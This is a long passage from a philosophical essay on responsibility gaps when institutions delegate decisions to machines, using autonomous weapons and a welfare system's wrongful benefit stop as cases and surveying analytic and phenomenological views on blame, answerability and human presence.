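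Nyholm supports this with the example of a bank robbery. An adult plans it and brings along a child, who holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery while the adult watches, ready to give orders. Most people would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm thinks officers are similarly responsible when they set a military robot's goals and will stop using it if it performs badly.

The robbery is an easy case because the adult intends the crime. Nyholm also describes a parent who has a small child rake leaves, which is closer to what most offices do with their software. If the child hits a passer-by with the rake, the parent should apologise, but whether she is to blame depends on how well she was watching and whether she should have foreseen the accident. Matthias thought nobody could answer these questions in a way that would put the blame on the makers of learning machines.

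There may also be several people in charge. Engineers who monitor a fleet of cars and update its software could be more responsible for a crash than the passenger. Nyholm suggests asking who can start or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. He doesn't say how to weigh the answers, but he adds that owners and people in certain roles may have responsibilities even without direct control. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that responsibility gaps remain a worry when many people are involved without an obvious shared project. Hallam's welfare office, its contractor and the supplier of its model, for example, may have only a commercial relationship.

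In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) denies that people and machines act together. Two friends who go for a walk act together in a way that two strangers who happen to walk side by side do not. Köhler argues that supervising a machine isn't enough for joint action, and that current systems probably lack the capacities it requires. He agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible but offers a simpler explanation, that people use these machines as instruments, much as they use animals. A farmer who sets her dog on a trespasser is responsible for the bite whether or not she and the dog are partners. But if a gentle dog bites a visitor without warning, the farmer may have an excuse, so on Köhler's account users may also have an excuse when a machine causes harm that none of them could have expected.

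Nyholm accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost control of machines and could no longer stop or update them. His argument covers only systems that still have someone in charge.

### Control over a risk

The commander of an autonomous weapon does not choose its targets. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that she can be responsible anyway, even if responsibility requires control and control is hard to achieve. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

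1. if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, then loses contact with it. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target and bombs them. By Himmelreich's definition, she did not control this strike, because in similar situations the drone would have bombed something else or nothing. But she did control a broader outcome, that the drone goes out and bombs some targets or none. This outcome occurs if and only if she gives the order, so she controlled the risk of such a strike.

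Himmelreich compares her to a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two people at random. The killer doesn't control which one dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. The comparison is imperfect because the killer wants someone dead, so Himmelreich adds a case with good intentions. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to answer for taking the risk, even if she isn't to blame. She would be to blame if she had been negligent or reckless.

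A defender of the gap might reply that the commander couldn't foresee what the drone would do. Himmelreich thinks people must meet a higher standard of foresight when the stakes are high and when their role is to decide on behalf of others. Any weapon will obviously hit the wrong people sometimes, and armies test their weapons to find out how often. He thinks the same reasoning applies if the drone attacks prisoners deliberately, since the commander also took that risk.

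His solution has a price, which he sets out as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander had no control over this strike.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for this strike.

Himmelreich rejects the third claim. Others reject the second, including philosophers who trace responsibility to an earlier act and those who think people can be responsible for outcomes that depend on luck. Himmelreich notes that someone could reject the first by adopting Fischer and Ravizza's weaker notion of control.

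If Himmelreich is right, the commander is responsible for taking a risk but not, strictly speaking, for the soldiers' deaths. Another commander who sent the same drone on the same patrol, and was lucky that nobody died, took the same risk. Yet the soldiers' families seem entitled to an answer from the first commander that nobody can ask of the second. Himmelreich replies that it can still be right to say "she is responsible for their deaths", because her control over the risk justifies holding her responsible.

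It is also easy to control an outcome as broad as "some targets or none", which in practice means controlling whether to send the drone. Sparrow never denied that officers have this control, but he thought it unfair to blame them for what a truly independent machine then did. Himmelreich leaves open how unlikely a harm can be and still count as part of the risk someone took. He also leaves open when the commander is to blame as well as answerable.

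### Is anything missing?

Other critics doubt that there is a responsibility gap. In 2017, Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer asked whether technology blurs accountability, and argued that our everyday idea of responsibility is robust enough to cope. Someone may be to blame even if we don't know who, as with the chewing gum in the street.

Better records would make it easier to find out who was responsible. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, points out that human decisions in war have always been opaque, because soldiers act under stress with imperfect information and unreliable memories. A computer can log the information it used and the options it rejected, and investigators can use the log to hold a commander responsible. Still, even a perfect log may show that each person made only a trivial mistake, in which case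 the blame they deserve could be much less than the harm seems to warrant.

Daniel Tigard goes further. As Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard thinks that much of the debate is confused. If we can trace a machine's conduct to a person, she is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, then nobody is a fitting target, and the demand for someone to blame is a mistake. (More controversially, Tigard also suggests that some machines might bear some kinds of responsibility.)

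Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give a stricter version of this argument. They define a responsibility gap as a case where blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, although no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. Nobody can have a reason to do the impossible.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

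So a responsibility gap, as they define it, cannot exist. They think people believe in gaps because they forget that a terrible event can be nobody's fault, or because they overlook people who are indirectly to blame. They call Sparrow's comparison of the machine with a human pilot an anthropomorphic mistake. In their view, a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a small child, and nobody thinks it strange that small children aren't blamed.

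The argument works against anyone who says that blame is both fitting and impossible, but not against someone who says only that blame *seems* fitting, as it does to most people when they hear about the drone. It also doesn't refute Sparrow's main claim. He thinks that armies ought to make sure someone is responsible for the deaths they cause, and there is no contradiction in an army failing to do so. Parents who leave a loaded gun with a small child, for example, have arranged things badly even though the child is blameless.

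According to Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Peter Königs doubts that a responsibility gap would matter if there were one, since an insurance fund can compensate victims and nobody deserves punishment where nobody did wrong. Kiener agrees that few writers have explained why a gap is bad, but observes that many people strongly feel that it is. Sparrow objects to a gap out of respect for the dead, so a payment from a fund would not satisfy him.

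### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that a problem remains once the responsibility gap has gone, and that people should worry about control gaps instead. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have, or should imitate if it is a machine that can't respond to moral reasons. The drunk driver has a control gap because alcohol has weakened her ability to respond to what matters on the road, but a sober, careful driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes doesn't have one.

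On their account, an agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its type. The limit can be lower for machines than for people, because we may forgive flaws that are part of being human but not the same flaws in a machine that need not have them. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close control gaps, which they can do by engineering the machine to be safer, giving people meaningful control over it, changing the rules and surroundings in which it works, or, more ambitiously, building machines that are moral agents themselves.

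This is useful advice for the welfare office. A system that stops payments but can't read a letter explaining the payments has a control gap, and the office ought to fix it before anyone loses her rent money. The office still needs to know how many wrongful stops are acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are less helpful on this, since they say a blameless accident falls within acceptable risk, however tragic. The office can't decide whether Hallam's case was such an accident without knowing whether anyone was to blame for it, which is the question it started with.

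### Making amends without being to blame

Goetze argues that people can have duties to put things right without being to blame. In Goetze's example, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, and the parents are expected to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, the other guests would think they had misunderstood something about being parents. The parents are morally entangled with their child, meaning that it isn't clear where their agency ends and the child's begins. Although the child acted alone, the parents have shaped the child's character for years.

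Goetze thinks software developers are entangled with their systems in a similar way. Even if a system learns its own rules, its developers chose the data it learned from, decided what would count as success and judged when its training was finished. They are also in the best position to foresee and correct its errors. When it does harm, they should therefore apologise, offer compensation where they can, explain what happened and change the system. They can take some credit when it does good, just as a dog's owner can when the dog rescues a stranger.

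On this view, the more important a connection is to a person's identity, the stronger the entanglement and the duty it creates. That seems right for families but wrong for firms. A programmer who sees her job only as a way to pay the mortgage would owe Hallam less than a colleague whose work is central to his identity, even if they wrote the faulty code together. A better test might be how much each contributed or profited, but then the duty would no longer rest on identity.

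### Too many people to answer

Bernard Williams imagined a sober, careful lorry driver who runs over a child who has stepped into the road. Williams used the case to describe a special kind of regret. Kiener uses it to argue that the driver is morally answerable, though he did nothing wrong. On Kiener's view, the driver owes the child's parents an account of what happened, even if it amounts to "I did my best, but I failed", and he would wrong them if he dismissed it as bad luck.

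Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, where "strict" means that it doesn't require any fault. A person is answerable in this way for a harm if she

1. caused it or contributed to it, and
2. had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

He bases this on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to do what it requires. A father who couldn't take his children to the beach today has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least saying sorry. The lorry driver was supposed to keep pedestrians safe. Since he can no longer keep the child safe, the next best thing includes answering to the parents.

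When an AI system does harm, many people meet both conditions. Kiener imagines Carol, who programmed a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, its owner, who fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. One foggy day the car mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, accelerates and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so Carol and Dan both contributed to it, and both had a duty to guard against crashes. Kiener holds them both answerable for the whole crash. Like Zimmerman, he denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. Testers, regulators and the designers of the warning lights may be answerable too, although those who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer.

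He concludes that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility. This is a problem in its own right, because nobody has time to hold everyone answerable, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

David Enoch and Kiener have both argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, and Kiener has applied this to autonomous weapons. One objection is that volunteering in this way doesn't make someone responsible. Kiener now replies that the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others, and that by stepping forward she allows people to turn to her without treating her unjustly. In a welfare office, the volunteer could be the director who signs the letter of apology. She could also be a junior official whose manager suggested that she volunteer, and turning to her would hardly be just.

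Many philosophers would deny that the lorry driver is answerable. Shoemaker denies it explicitly, because the driver has no reason to defend hitting the child and none to change how he drives. Smith, too, holds people answerable only for what reflects their judgement. These philosophers could accept that the driver ought to speak to the parents but call this a duty of decency, which would leave the gap in responsibility open. Kiener replies that even if they are right, they still have to explain why blame is needed as well, once everyone involved has to explain themselves. He allows blame where the explanations reveal a fault. His challenge is a good one for real accidents, but it also shows how little strict answerability can guarantee, since Hallam might get forty letters telling her that the writer did his best and still owe two months' rent.

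### Gaps worth having

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument concerns tragic choices, where obligations conflict and a person does something wrong or regrettable whatever she chooses. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may have good reason to save the younger one and still feel that she has failed the other.

According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that the choices aren't tragic, handing them to someone else, or making them and living with the guilt and blame. When they hand a choice to another person, that person bears the burden instead. Facebook's content moderators, for instance, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to, and many find the job very distressing. A machine would feel no distress. If a hospital let a reliable system weigh the competing claims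 on its budget, nobody would need to suffer over the result, provided people also stopped looking for someone to hold responsible.

Danaher recognises that delegating tragic choices to machines has drawbacks. People who always delegate hard choices may lose the ability to make them. Companies might also pass off ordinary decisions as tragic ones to avoid blame, and he discusses critics who accuse Facebook of deflecting blame onto its algorithms, which let advertisers target antisemites. He therefore wants institutions to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it really is tragic. If something goes badly wrong, an insurance fund could compensate the victims.

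Delegating these decisions has a further drawback for the people who lose out. A programmer often has to state exactly how a system should trade one value against another, which makes the tragedy of the choice harder to ignore. Danaher replies that designers can build systems that don't reveal how they weigh those values, and that this is sometimes an advantage. It would be an advantage for the managers, but a patient who didn't get her treatment would have no way to find out why.

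Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating doesn't reduce responsibility. If hospital managers would have been responsible for dividing the budget themselves, they are equally responsible when they have a machine do it. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice itself could not be. He also says it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice. But if so, we could stop blaming the doctors and managers who make such choices, and no machine would be necessary. Danaher's best remaining argument is that people find it hard to stop blaming one another, or themselves, and a machine might help them do so.

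### What Ruth Hallam can ask for

In the fifth welfare arrangement, a system stopped Hallam's benefit under a rule that a committee had agreed a year earlier, and no one looked at her case. What she gets depends on which of the main approaches to responsibility is applied.

| Approach | Blame | Answerability | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | The committee, if it should have foreseen the error | Whoever is to blame | Whoever is to blame |
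| Machines as partners or instruments | Depends on what those in charge could foresee | Those who use the system and can stop it | Depends on their role |
| Control over a risk | Only for negligence or recklessness | The committee, for taking the risk | Perhaps an apology |
| Moral entanglement | None needed | Developers and officials owe an explanation | Apology, compensation and a better system |
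| Strict answerability | Only if an inquiry finds fault | Everyone who contributed and had a duty to prevent wrongful stops | Sometimes an apology |
| Control gaps | Anyone who neglected the duty to close them | Not settled | A duty to prevent the next error |
| Welcome gaps | None, if the choice was tragic | None, if the choice was tragic | An insurance fund |

Danaher's argument doesn't help the office, because this choice wasn't tragic. Hallam was entitled to the money, and paying her would have wronged nobody. Tigard and Königs give her only a reason to stop looking for a culprit if there isn't one.

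There probably is one. Back pay is common enough that any experienced caseworker could have warned the committee about it, and the committee could have had someone check each file before a payment stopped. If its members didn't ask, they risked other people's rent for no good reason, and by tracing they are to blame even though they were absent. Suppose instead that they had consulted widely and tested the system, and the error was a freakish one. They would then not be to blame, but Himmelreich and Kiener would still say that the committee must answer to her, and Goetze would still say that the people behind the system should apologise and try to make good her losses.

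The committee can answer for the rule. Its members can tell Hallam why they chose that income limit and why they thought it safe to let a system apply it alone, but not why they decided to stop *her* benefit, because none of them made that decision.

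## Why do some philosophers tie responsibility to a bodily encounter?

Some philosophers believe it matters for responsibility that none of the people who wrote the rule ever thought about Ruth Hallam. In their view, people first become responsible by meeting someone who can suffer, and an institution that decides by rule or by machine may prevent that meeting. Most of these philosophers belong to phenomenology, a movement that Edmund Husserl founded in Germany at the start of the twentieth century.

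Phenomenologists study how things appear in experience. Someone looking at a house from the street sees only one wall but experiences a whole house, with rooms inside. A physicist can explain how the light reaches her eyes, while a phenomenologist describes what she experiences and asks what allows a wall to look like a house. In *Alterity and Transcendence*, the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas (1999) borrows Husserl's image of blinders to describe how people absorbed in an object overlook the wider experience that gives it its meaning. Phenomenologists try to recover that experience.

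In ethics, phenomenologists use this method to study how a person comes to feel that someone else has a claim on her. They focus less on the conditions for responsibility that Aristotle and his successors listed.

### The face of another person

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas*, Levinas described what happens when one person encounters another, rather than setting out an ethical theory. He thought people feel this encounter in their bodies before they reflect on it.

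Levinas uses "face" to mean a person's defenceless exposure to others. Whatever expression she puts on, she is mortal, and someone could kill her. He thinks people experience this exposure as a command, "Thou shalt not kill", without first working out what they owe her. In his view, the command also obliges them to answer for her life and not to leave her to die alone.

For Levinas, this responsibility has no limit. He says that anyone who claims to be doing his duty is lying, because nobody ever finishes meeting their obligations to another person. He compares the responsible person to a hostage, who answers for things he has not done and is obligated without being guilty. So Levinas is describing something closer to the forward-looking responsibility that officials have, though without a job description to limit it, rather than explaining when people deserve blame.

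He also holds that a responsible person "cannot delegate" this responsibility. As an argument about delegated decisions, his view is roughly this:

1. A person becomes responsible for someone else by encountering her vulnerability, before agreeing to anything.
2. Nobody can pass this responsibility on.
3. A machine can sort cases under rules, but it does not experience anyone's vulnerability as a demand.
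4. Therefore people who have a machine decide about others remain responsible for them, and if no person attends to those others, nobody is meeting that responsibility.

This is almost the opposite of what Matthias concluded about learning machines. If nobody can delegate responsibility, handing a decision to a machine can't create a responsibility gap. But Levinas would be little help to an inquiry into Hallam's lost rent, because on his view the careful official is as responsible as the careless one.

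The argument also requires less bodily presence than the word "face" suggests. Levinas denies that proximity is a short distance in space. He takes an example from Vasily Grossman's novel *Life and Fate*, in which relatives of political prisoners queue for news at the Lubyanka prison in Moscow. A woman in the queue can see only the backs of the people ahead of her, but their stretched necks and raised shoulders seem to cry and sob. Levinas counts these backs as faces. If he is right, a claimant's handwritten letter could presumably count as a face too.

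### When a third person arrives

Suppose an official sits across the desk from Hallam, sees how upset she is and wants to put her case first. Some of the other claimants have greater needs, but he has not met them. Acting on his feelings would be unfair to them.

Levinas saw this problem and called it the arrival of the third party. The third person is also a neighbour, with as strong a claim on me as the person in front of me. I have to ask who comes first, and what these two people may have done to each other. To answer, I have to compare people whom Levinas considers incomparable. Such comparisons require knowledge, laws, courts and political institutions that treat citizens as equals. Justice therefore limits the boundless responsibility of the encounter, though Levinas thinks justice also grows out of it.

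He does not fully settle how the two fit together. In an interview he admires what a character in Grossman's novel calls the little goodness, such as an old woman's gift of bread to a convict at the roadside. He agrees with Grossman that this goodness disappears as soon as anyone organises it, but he also says that people cannot do without organised justice. He argues that institutions must always be checked against the responsibility they came from, since otherwise justice may turn into political calculation.

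In a 1984 essay he applied this to computers. He wrote that one person's responsibility for another calls for "the watchfulness of persons", who cannot be content with bringing cases under a general rule, "as the computer is capable of doing". The system that stopped Hallam's benefit handled cases in much this way.

But Levinas objects to people who apply a rule and look no further. He does not say that a person must make every decision. A supervisor who searched the files for claimants the rule had treated badly would be watchful, even if she never met them and a machine had made the original decisions. An official who told Hallam in person that the limit was the limit, without reading her employer's letter, would not be watchful.

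Levinas also thinks it matters how people understand the origin of institutions. If the state exists to stop people from attacking one another, an office that keeps order and pays most claimants correctly has done its job. If the state exists because nobody can be fully responsible to everyone at once, the office still owes something to the people its rules have failed.

### Responsibility without limits

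Many readers have doubted that Levinas's descriptions prove as much as he wants. Evink (2025), in *Subjects, Worlds, and Ethics*, argues that when Levinas describes enjoying the air and the earth, living in a house or working, he shows people depending on the world as well as acting on it. Levinas nevertheless interprets all this as domination of the world, which only another human being, coming from outside, can interrupt, making a person responsible. Evink thinks the descriptions show interaction, and that Levinas has imposed this interpretation on them.

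Evink adds that Levinas's own method cannot justify his claim about the face. Levinas holds that another person has moral authority because she always escapes my understanding. But then no description of my experience could show that she has it, and Evink calls the claim dogmatic. He also observes that people learn from the encounter that they are responsible, but not what they should do.

Evink explains that Jacques Derrida, another French philosopher, extended this responsibility from human beings to animals, things and everything else, and denied that anyone can finally rank one claim above another. In his view, someone who feeds her cat every day is sacrificing thousands of children whom she does not feed. Derrida also thought that responsibility depends on rules failing to settle every case. If a complete system of principles could settle them all, people could calculate the answers,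 and a machine could make their ethical and legal decisions for them.

Evink objects that such a demanding idea of responsibility is self-defeating. People who will fail whatever they do may despair, or may stop caring which way they fail. A caseworker with three hundred files could reasonably wonder why she should open Hallam's if leaving any other file shut would be an equal betrayal.

The alternative Evink prefers comes from the Czech philosopher Jan Patočka. For Patočka, people always find themselves in a world of nature, culture and other people, and whatever they do is a response to something in it. He describes human life as three movements. In the first, people depend on others who accept them and keep them alive. In the second, they work, cooperate and fight to make a living. In the third, they begin to question the customs they grew up with. Once they see that they could live differently,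 they have to account for how they live, and Evink thinks this is when responsibility becomes conscious.

On Patočka's view, the call to responsibility comes from within particular situations, so people can distinguish personal from collective responsibility, legal from moral, and direct from indirect. The caseworker is responsible for reading the letters in her files, and the committee for its rule. Nobody has to be responsible for everything, and people can owe Hallam an account without having seen her face. Evink calls this view practical, and it is more practical than Levinas's, but Patočka gives no test for who owes what. A welfare office would still have to trace the choices and risks that led to the error.

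### Understanding people through the body

Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a contemporary of Levinas in Paris, gave the body a more ordinary role. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) he argued that people see the anger in a gesture directly, rather than inferring it from the movement. He described a baby of fifteen months who opens its mouth when an adult takes one of its fingers between his teeth and pretends to bite. The baby has hardly ever seen its own face in a mirror, so he reasoned that it understands what the adult is doing because it can bite too, not because it compares the two faces.

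In *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, Cheng and Zhang (2025) use Merleau-Ponty's term "intercorporeality" for the direct connection between living bodies. They think it explains why people who see someone in pain feel an impulse to help before they begin to reason.

Merleau-Ponty did not write about delegated decisions, but others can build an argument from his work:

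1. People first understand what others feel and intend through their own bodies.
2. A machine has no living body, and an official who reads only a file has no contact with the claimant's.
3. Some decisions about people require this kind of understanding.
4. Therefore a machine, or an official who reads only the file, is badly placed to make those decisions.

The third premise is true of some decisions. A nurse judging a confused patient's pain will learn more at the bedside than from the notes. It isn't true of Hallam's case, where the mistake was about money and the evidence was a letter. Meeting her might have made things worse. The official might have taken calm as a sign that she could manage without the payment, or nervousness as a sign that she had something to hide.

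Merleau-Ponty himself gives a reason to doubt the second premise. He observed that a blind man who is used to his stick feels the pavement at its tip and no longer feels the stick pressing on his hand. If a tool can become part of how someone perceives, a camera might too. Mark Coeckelbergh has argued that drone crews who watch people for long periods can begin to see them as people. A video call still differs from a meeting, because neither person can touch the other, but only in degree.

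### Risk, grip and trust

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the difference went deeper. In *On the Internet* (2001, revised in 2009) he criticised telepresence, technology that lets people perceive and act at a distance. He took from Merleau-Ponty the idea that the body looks for the best grip on a situation. A visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting and moves closer to a small one, usually without thinking about it, until she can see it properly. Someone watching through a camera often can't move like this, and Dreyfus believed she also loses her sense of what is important in the scene.

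He took his view of commitment from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, for whom a serious commitment defines a person's life and exposes her to loss. *The internet, identity and intellectual capital* (Petrik, Kilybayev and Shormanbayeva, 2014) illustrates this with two fathers. The first takes no interest in his children, for which he deserves blame, and they remain part of his history whatever he does. The second has virtual children in the online world Second Life and can walk away from them as easily as he changes a television channel.

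Applied to delegated decisions, Dreyfus's argument becomes:

1. To be committed to people, one must risk something that one cannot simply take back.
2. One must also have a grip on their situation, which depends on having a body that is in it.
3. Telepresence removes the risk and weakens the grip.
4. Therefore someone who decides about people through a screen cannot be fully committed to them, and a machine, which risks nothing, cannot be committed at all.

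Many committed people run no risk of this kind, which is a problem for the first premise. A surgeon operating on an unconscious patient is in no danger from her, and the official across the desk from Hallam will be paid whatever he decides. If he feels bound to get Hallam's case right, it is because of what could happen to her. Levinas takes a useful distinction from Rashi's medieval commentary on the Book of Genesis. When Jacob hears that his brother is marching towards him with four hundred men, Rashi explains, he is afraid that he may die and anguished that he may have to kill. A drone pilot in another country has no reason to fear for her own life, but she still has every reason to be anguished that she may have to kill.

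Petrik and colleagues report that by 2009 Dreyfus had softened his position, accepting that the internet can make people more effective if they are already committed to a cause in the real world. They argue that he still confused two kinds of commitment. A commitment is practically ultimate if a person organises her life around it, but it is epistemically ultimate only if she also treats it as beyond criticism. A doctor may devote her life to a treatment and still give it up if the evidence turns against it. This distinction helps an official, who can care deeply about her claimants and remain willing to learn from a file that she was wrong about one of them.

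Dreyfus also claimed that before I can trust someone to look after my interests when doing so harms his own, I must have been in the same room with him, when he could have hurt or humiliated me, and seen that he didn't. Critics reply that people can take advantage of one another at a distance. A manager can humiliate an employee by telephone, and people regularly humiliate one another on Facebook. If distant people can betray us, we can also learn to trust them by seeing that they don't. Dreyfus could reply that a person can end a call, so she is less vulnerable than she would be in a room. But Hallam can't escape the welfare office by hanging up. It can stop her rent money from any distance, so it has many chances to show that it won't abuse its power.

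The critics concede that most people would not want to conduct a marriage by video, but they think Dreyfus mistook this fact about what people usually do for a limit on what is possible. Some people, for instance, fall in love with prisoners who will never be released, and marry them.

They also deny that more presence always makes communication better. O'Hara, Black and Lipson (2009) asked early users of mobile video phones to keep diaries for five weeks. The average user made only one video call a fortnight. One participant said he had called a woman while she was still in her pyjamas, and she found it so invasive that she never used the phone again. Claimants may feel the same about an official who wants to see their homes. The choice of medium can also be part of the message, which is why ending a relationship by text seems cruel even when ending it was right. An office that tells Hallam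 about her lost income in an unsigned automatic letter may offend her for a similar reason.

Dreyfus's argument still leaves the worry that people who deal with one another through screens will care less. Seibt and Nørskov develop this worry from Martin Buber's contrast between speaking *to* a person, as "you", and treating her as an object, an "it". They suggest that disembodied communication separates the concepts people use from the more basic responses that make them want to act morally, and that robots which give a distant speaker a body might partly reconnect the two. They offer this as a hypothesis for cognitive scientists to test. If it is true, institutions have a reason to put their officials in contact with claimants, but it would not excuse an official who failed to care.

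### People as stock

Martin Heidegger worried less about distance than about what technology does to everything, near or far. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he argued that technology is a way of making things appear to us, as well as a collection of tools. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine makes the river appear as a supply of water power. Heidegger called things that appear this way standing reserve, meaning stock kept ready for use, and he called the whole outlook *Gestell*, or enframing.

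People can show up like this too. Heidegger pointed to talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. His forester walks the same paths as his grandfather did, but the timber industry now directs his work, whether he knows it or not. An argument about delegated decisions would run:

1. Modern technology discloses things as stock for people to order, store and use.
2. People who live with it come to see one another in the same way.
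3. Systems that process people as entries in a database encourage this.
4. Therefore an institution that delegates its decisions to such systems is likely to lose sight of those people as anyone it could wrong.

The danger is real. A manager whose screen shows only how many cases the system closed today has little reason to wonder who the people were. But Heidegger's examples don't require a machine to make a decision. People run the clinic, and they can treat patients as stock while standing next to them. A caseworker with a target of sixty interviews a day may be no better for Hallam than the software. The software might even be better, if its designers made it search for letters and signs of hardship that a rushed caseworker would miss.

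Heidegger's essay is also of little use for assigning responsibility. He thought enframing was a stage in the history of how things show up, which no individual had chosen and none could end by an act of will, and someone could easily turn that into an excuse. Patočka's account of modern Europe has much in common with Heidegger's, according to Evink, but his conclusion was more demanding. He thought that since the sixteenth century Europeans had cared more about having things than about how to live, and he asked people to resist this even when it required sacrifice.

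### From a robot's fall to a human duty

Cheng and Zhang apply phenomenology directly to machines, or at least to those with bodies, such as care robots and self-driving cars. They reject the question of whether a robot has the properties that would make it responsible. Responsibility, they argue, emerges between people and machines in three stages, each of which involves a form of empathy:

1. **Perceptual presentation.** People see the machine as more than a tool. A humanlike robot that struggles to stand up after a fall looks as if it is making an effort, whereas an industrial arm usually arouses no sympathy.
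2. **Situational embeddedness.** They place what happened in its setting and ask who had which duties. If a service robot injures a customer, they look past it to the owner or the manufacturer, and consider whether the engineers could have foreseen the accident.
3. **Ethical appeal.** The result reaches particular people as a demand to act. If faulty software caused a car crash, the company's leaders must accept responsibility, put things right and prevent another crash.

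Cheng and Zhang argue that responsibility arises when people respond to the effects of a machine's actions. In their view, only beings with feelings and intentions can respond in this way, and no machine now has them. They conclude that humans, among whom they include teams, organisations and even whole societies, remain responsible for what they delegate to machines.

The argument depends little on its three stages. They describe how people come to look for a responsible human, but don't guarantee that they will find one. The argument excludes the machine because the machine lacks feeling and intention, and Véliz reached the same conclusion from sentience without any stages. Cheng and Zhang also warn that the feelings in the first stage can mislead. People who think a robot has a mind are more likely to blame it when something goes wrong, and a family may watch an elderly relative less carefully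 because her robot looks friendly.

The system that stopped Hallam's benefit had no body, so people would not have felt empathy on seeing it. Cheng and Zhang allow that a victim can arouse the empathy instead, as when the public is angry on behalf of a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car. But then it makes no difference whether the machine has a body, and the theory depends on people noticing the victim.

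Cheng and Zhang's advice to institutions is more helpful, partly because it relies so little on physical presence. Before releasing a system, they want developers to imagine who might suffer from it and to consult the people it will affect. Disabled people, for example, could point out barriers in a robot's design. They describe such consultation as a way of making the face of the other present. Hallam's committee could have done this by inviting a few claimants to its meeting. It would then have met them a year before the decision, and they would not have been the people the decision harmed.

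### How responsibility begins and what it requires

Levinas, like Cheng and Zhang, infers what responsibility is from how people come to feel responsible, which is risky. Many children learn to add by counting on their fingers, but addition does not require fingers. Similarly, a person may learn what it means to hurt someone from the faces around her, and years later be responsible for hurting someone she never sees, like the soldier who buried the mine beside the footpath.

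*Drones, Distance, and Death* separates two questions: whether distance changes what people ought to do, and whether it changes how they think and feel about it. Hume saw the difference in the eighteenth century. He noted that a faithful servant may inspire more affection than Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history, but we don't conclude that the servant was the better man. We correct for the distance, as we do when a faraway tower looks small. The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks that distance sometimes affects our duties to help people, but never our duties not to harm them. Taking away money Hallam is entitled to looks more like harming her than like failing to help. If it is, then on Kamm's view the official's distance from her doesn't change what he owes her.

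Phenomenologists can answer that their account doesn't describe how children learn morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Levinas as investigating what lived experience must include for people to care about ethical reasoning at all. Someone who had never felt another person's vulnerability as a claim on her might treat the rule against killing like a rule of chess, which matters only to people who want to play.

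This is a better argument, but it supports a different conclusion, which is that beings who *can* feel such claims should make decisions about people, even if they don't feel one every time they decide. A judge who handles an appeal entirely on paper knows what prison does to people, and she is no less responsible for her ruling because the prisoner is in another city. So the argument gives some reason to doubt that an unfeeling machine could be responsible, but it gives no reason to excuse an absent human.

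### Which of the three claims gains support

Levinas, Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus give almost no support to the claim that only a present person can be responsible. Levinas, who writes the most about faces, holds that people are responsible for strangers and for things they have not done. Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus identify things that a distant person may fail to notice or feel, but officials who know this and still choose to decide at a distance are responsible for taking that risk.

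Levinas and Patočka lend some support to the claim that someone must be responsible. Neither would let a welfare office excuse itself by saying that the machine had decided. Levinas holds that people cannot hand over their responsibility, and Patočka that they have to account for the arrangements they keep. But the responsible person, whom Levinas calls a hostage, is obligated without being guilty, and Patočka asks people to explain themselves whether or not they did wrong, so neither shows that someone is to blame for every serious wrong.

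The arguments best support the claim that institutions owe people a present decider if "present" means attending to the case. Bodily presence is important for some decisions, such as judging a patient's pain. But Hallam needed someone to notice that the rule did not fit her, and an official could have done that by reading her employer's letter without meeting her. Levinas's term "watchfulness" describes what was missing well. It is harder to say whether she had a right to it or the office merely had good reason to provide it. That depends on what recognition respect, which gives due weight to a person's standing, requires of an office that could have paid her correctly without such watchfulness.

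## Are people owed a decision made by another human?

Suppose the welfare office replaces the system that stopped Ruth Hallam's benefit with one that never makes a mistake, and appoints a director who answers for everything it does. A year later Hallam's income does rise above the limit, and the system stops her payments. She has lost nothing she was entitled to, and everyone knows who is responsible. She may still object that no human decided what would happen to her.

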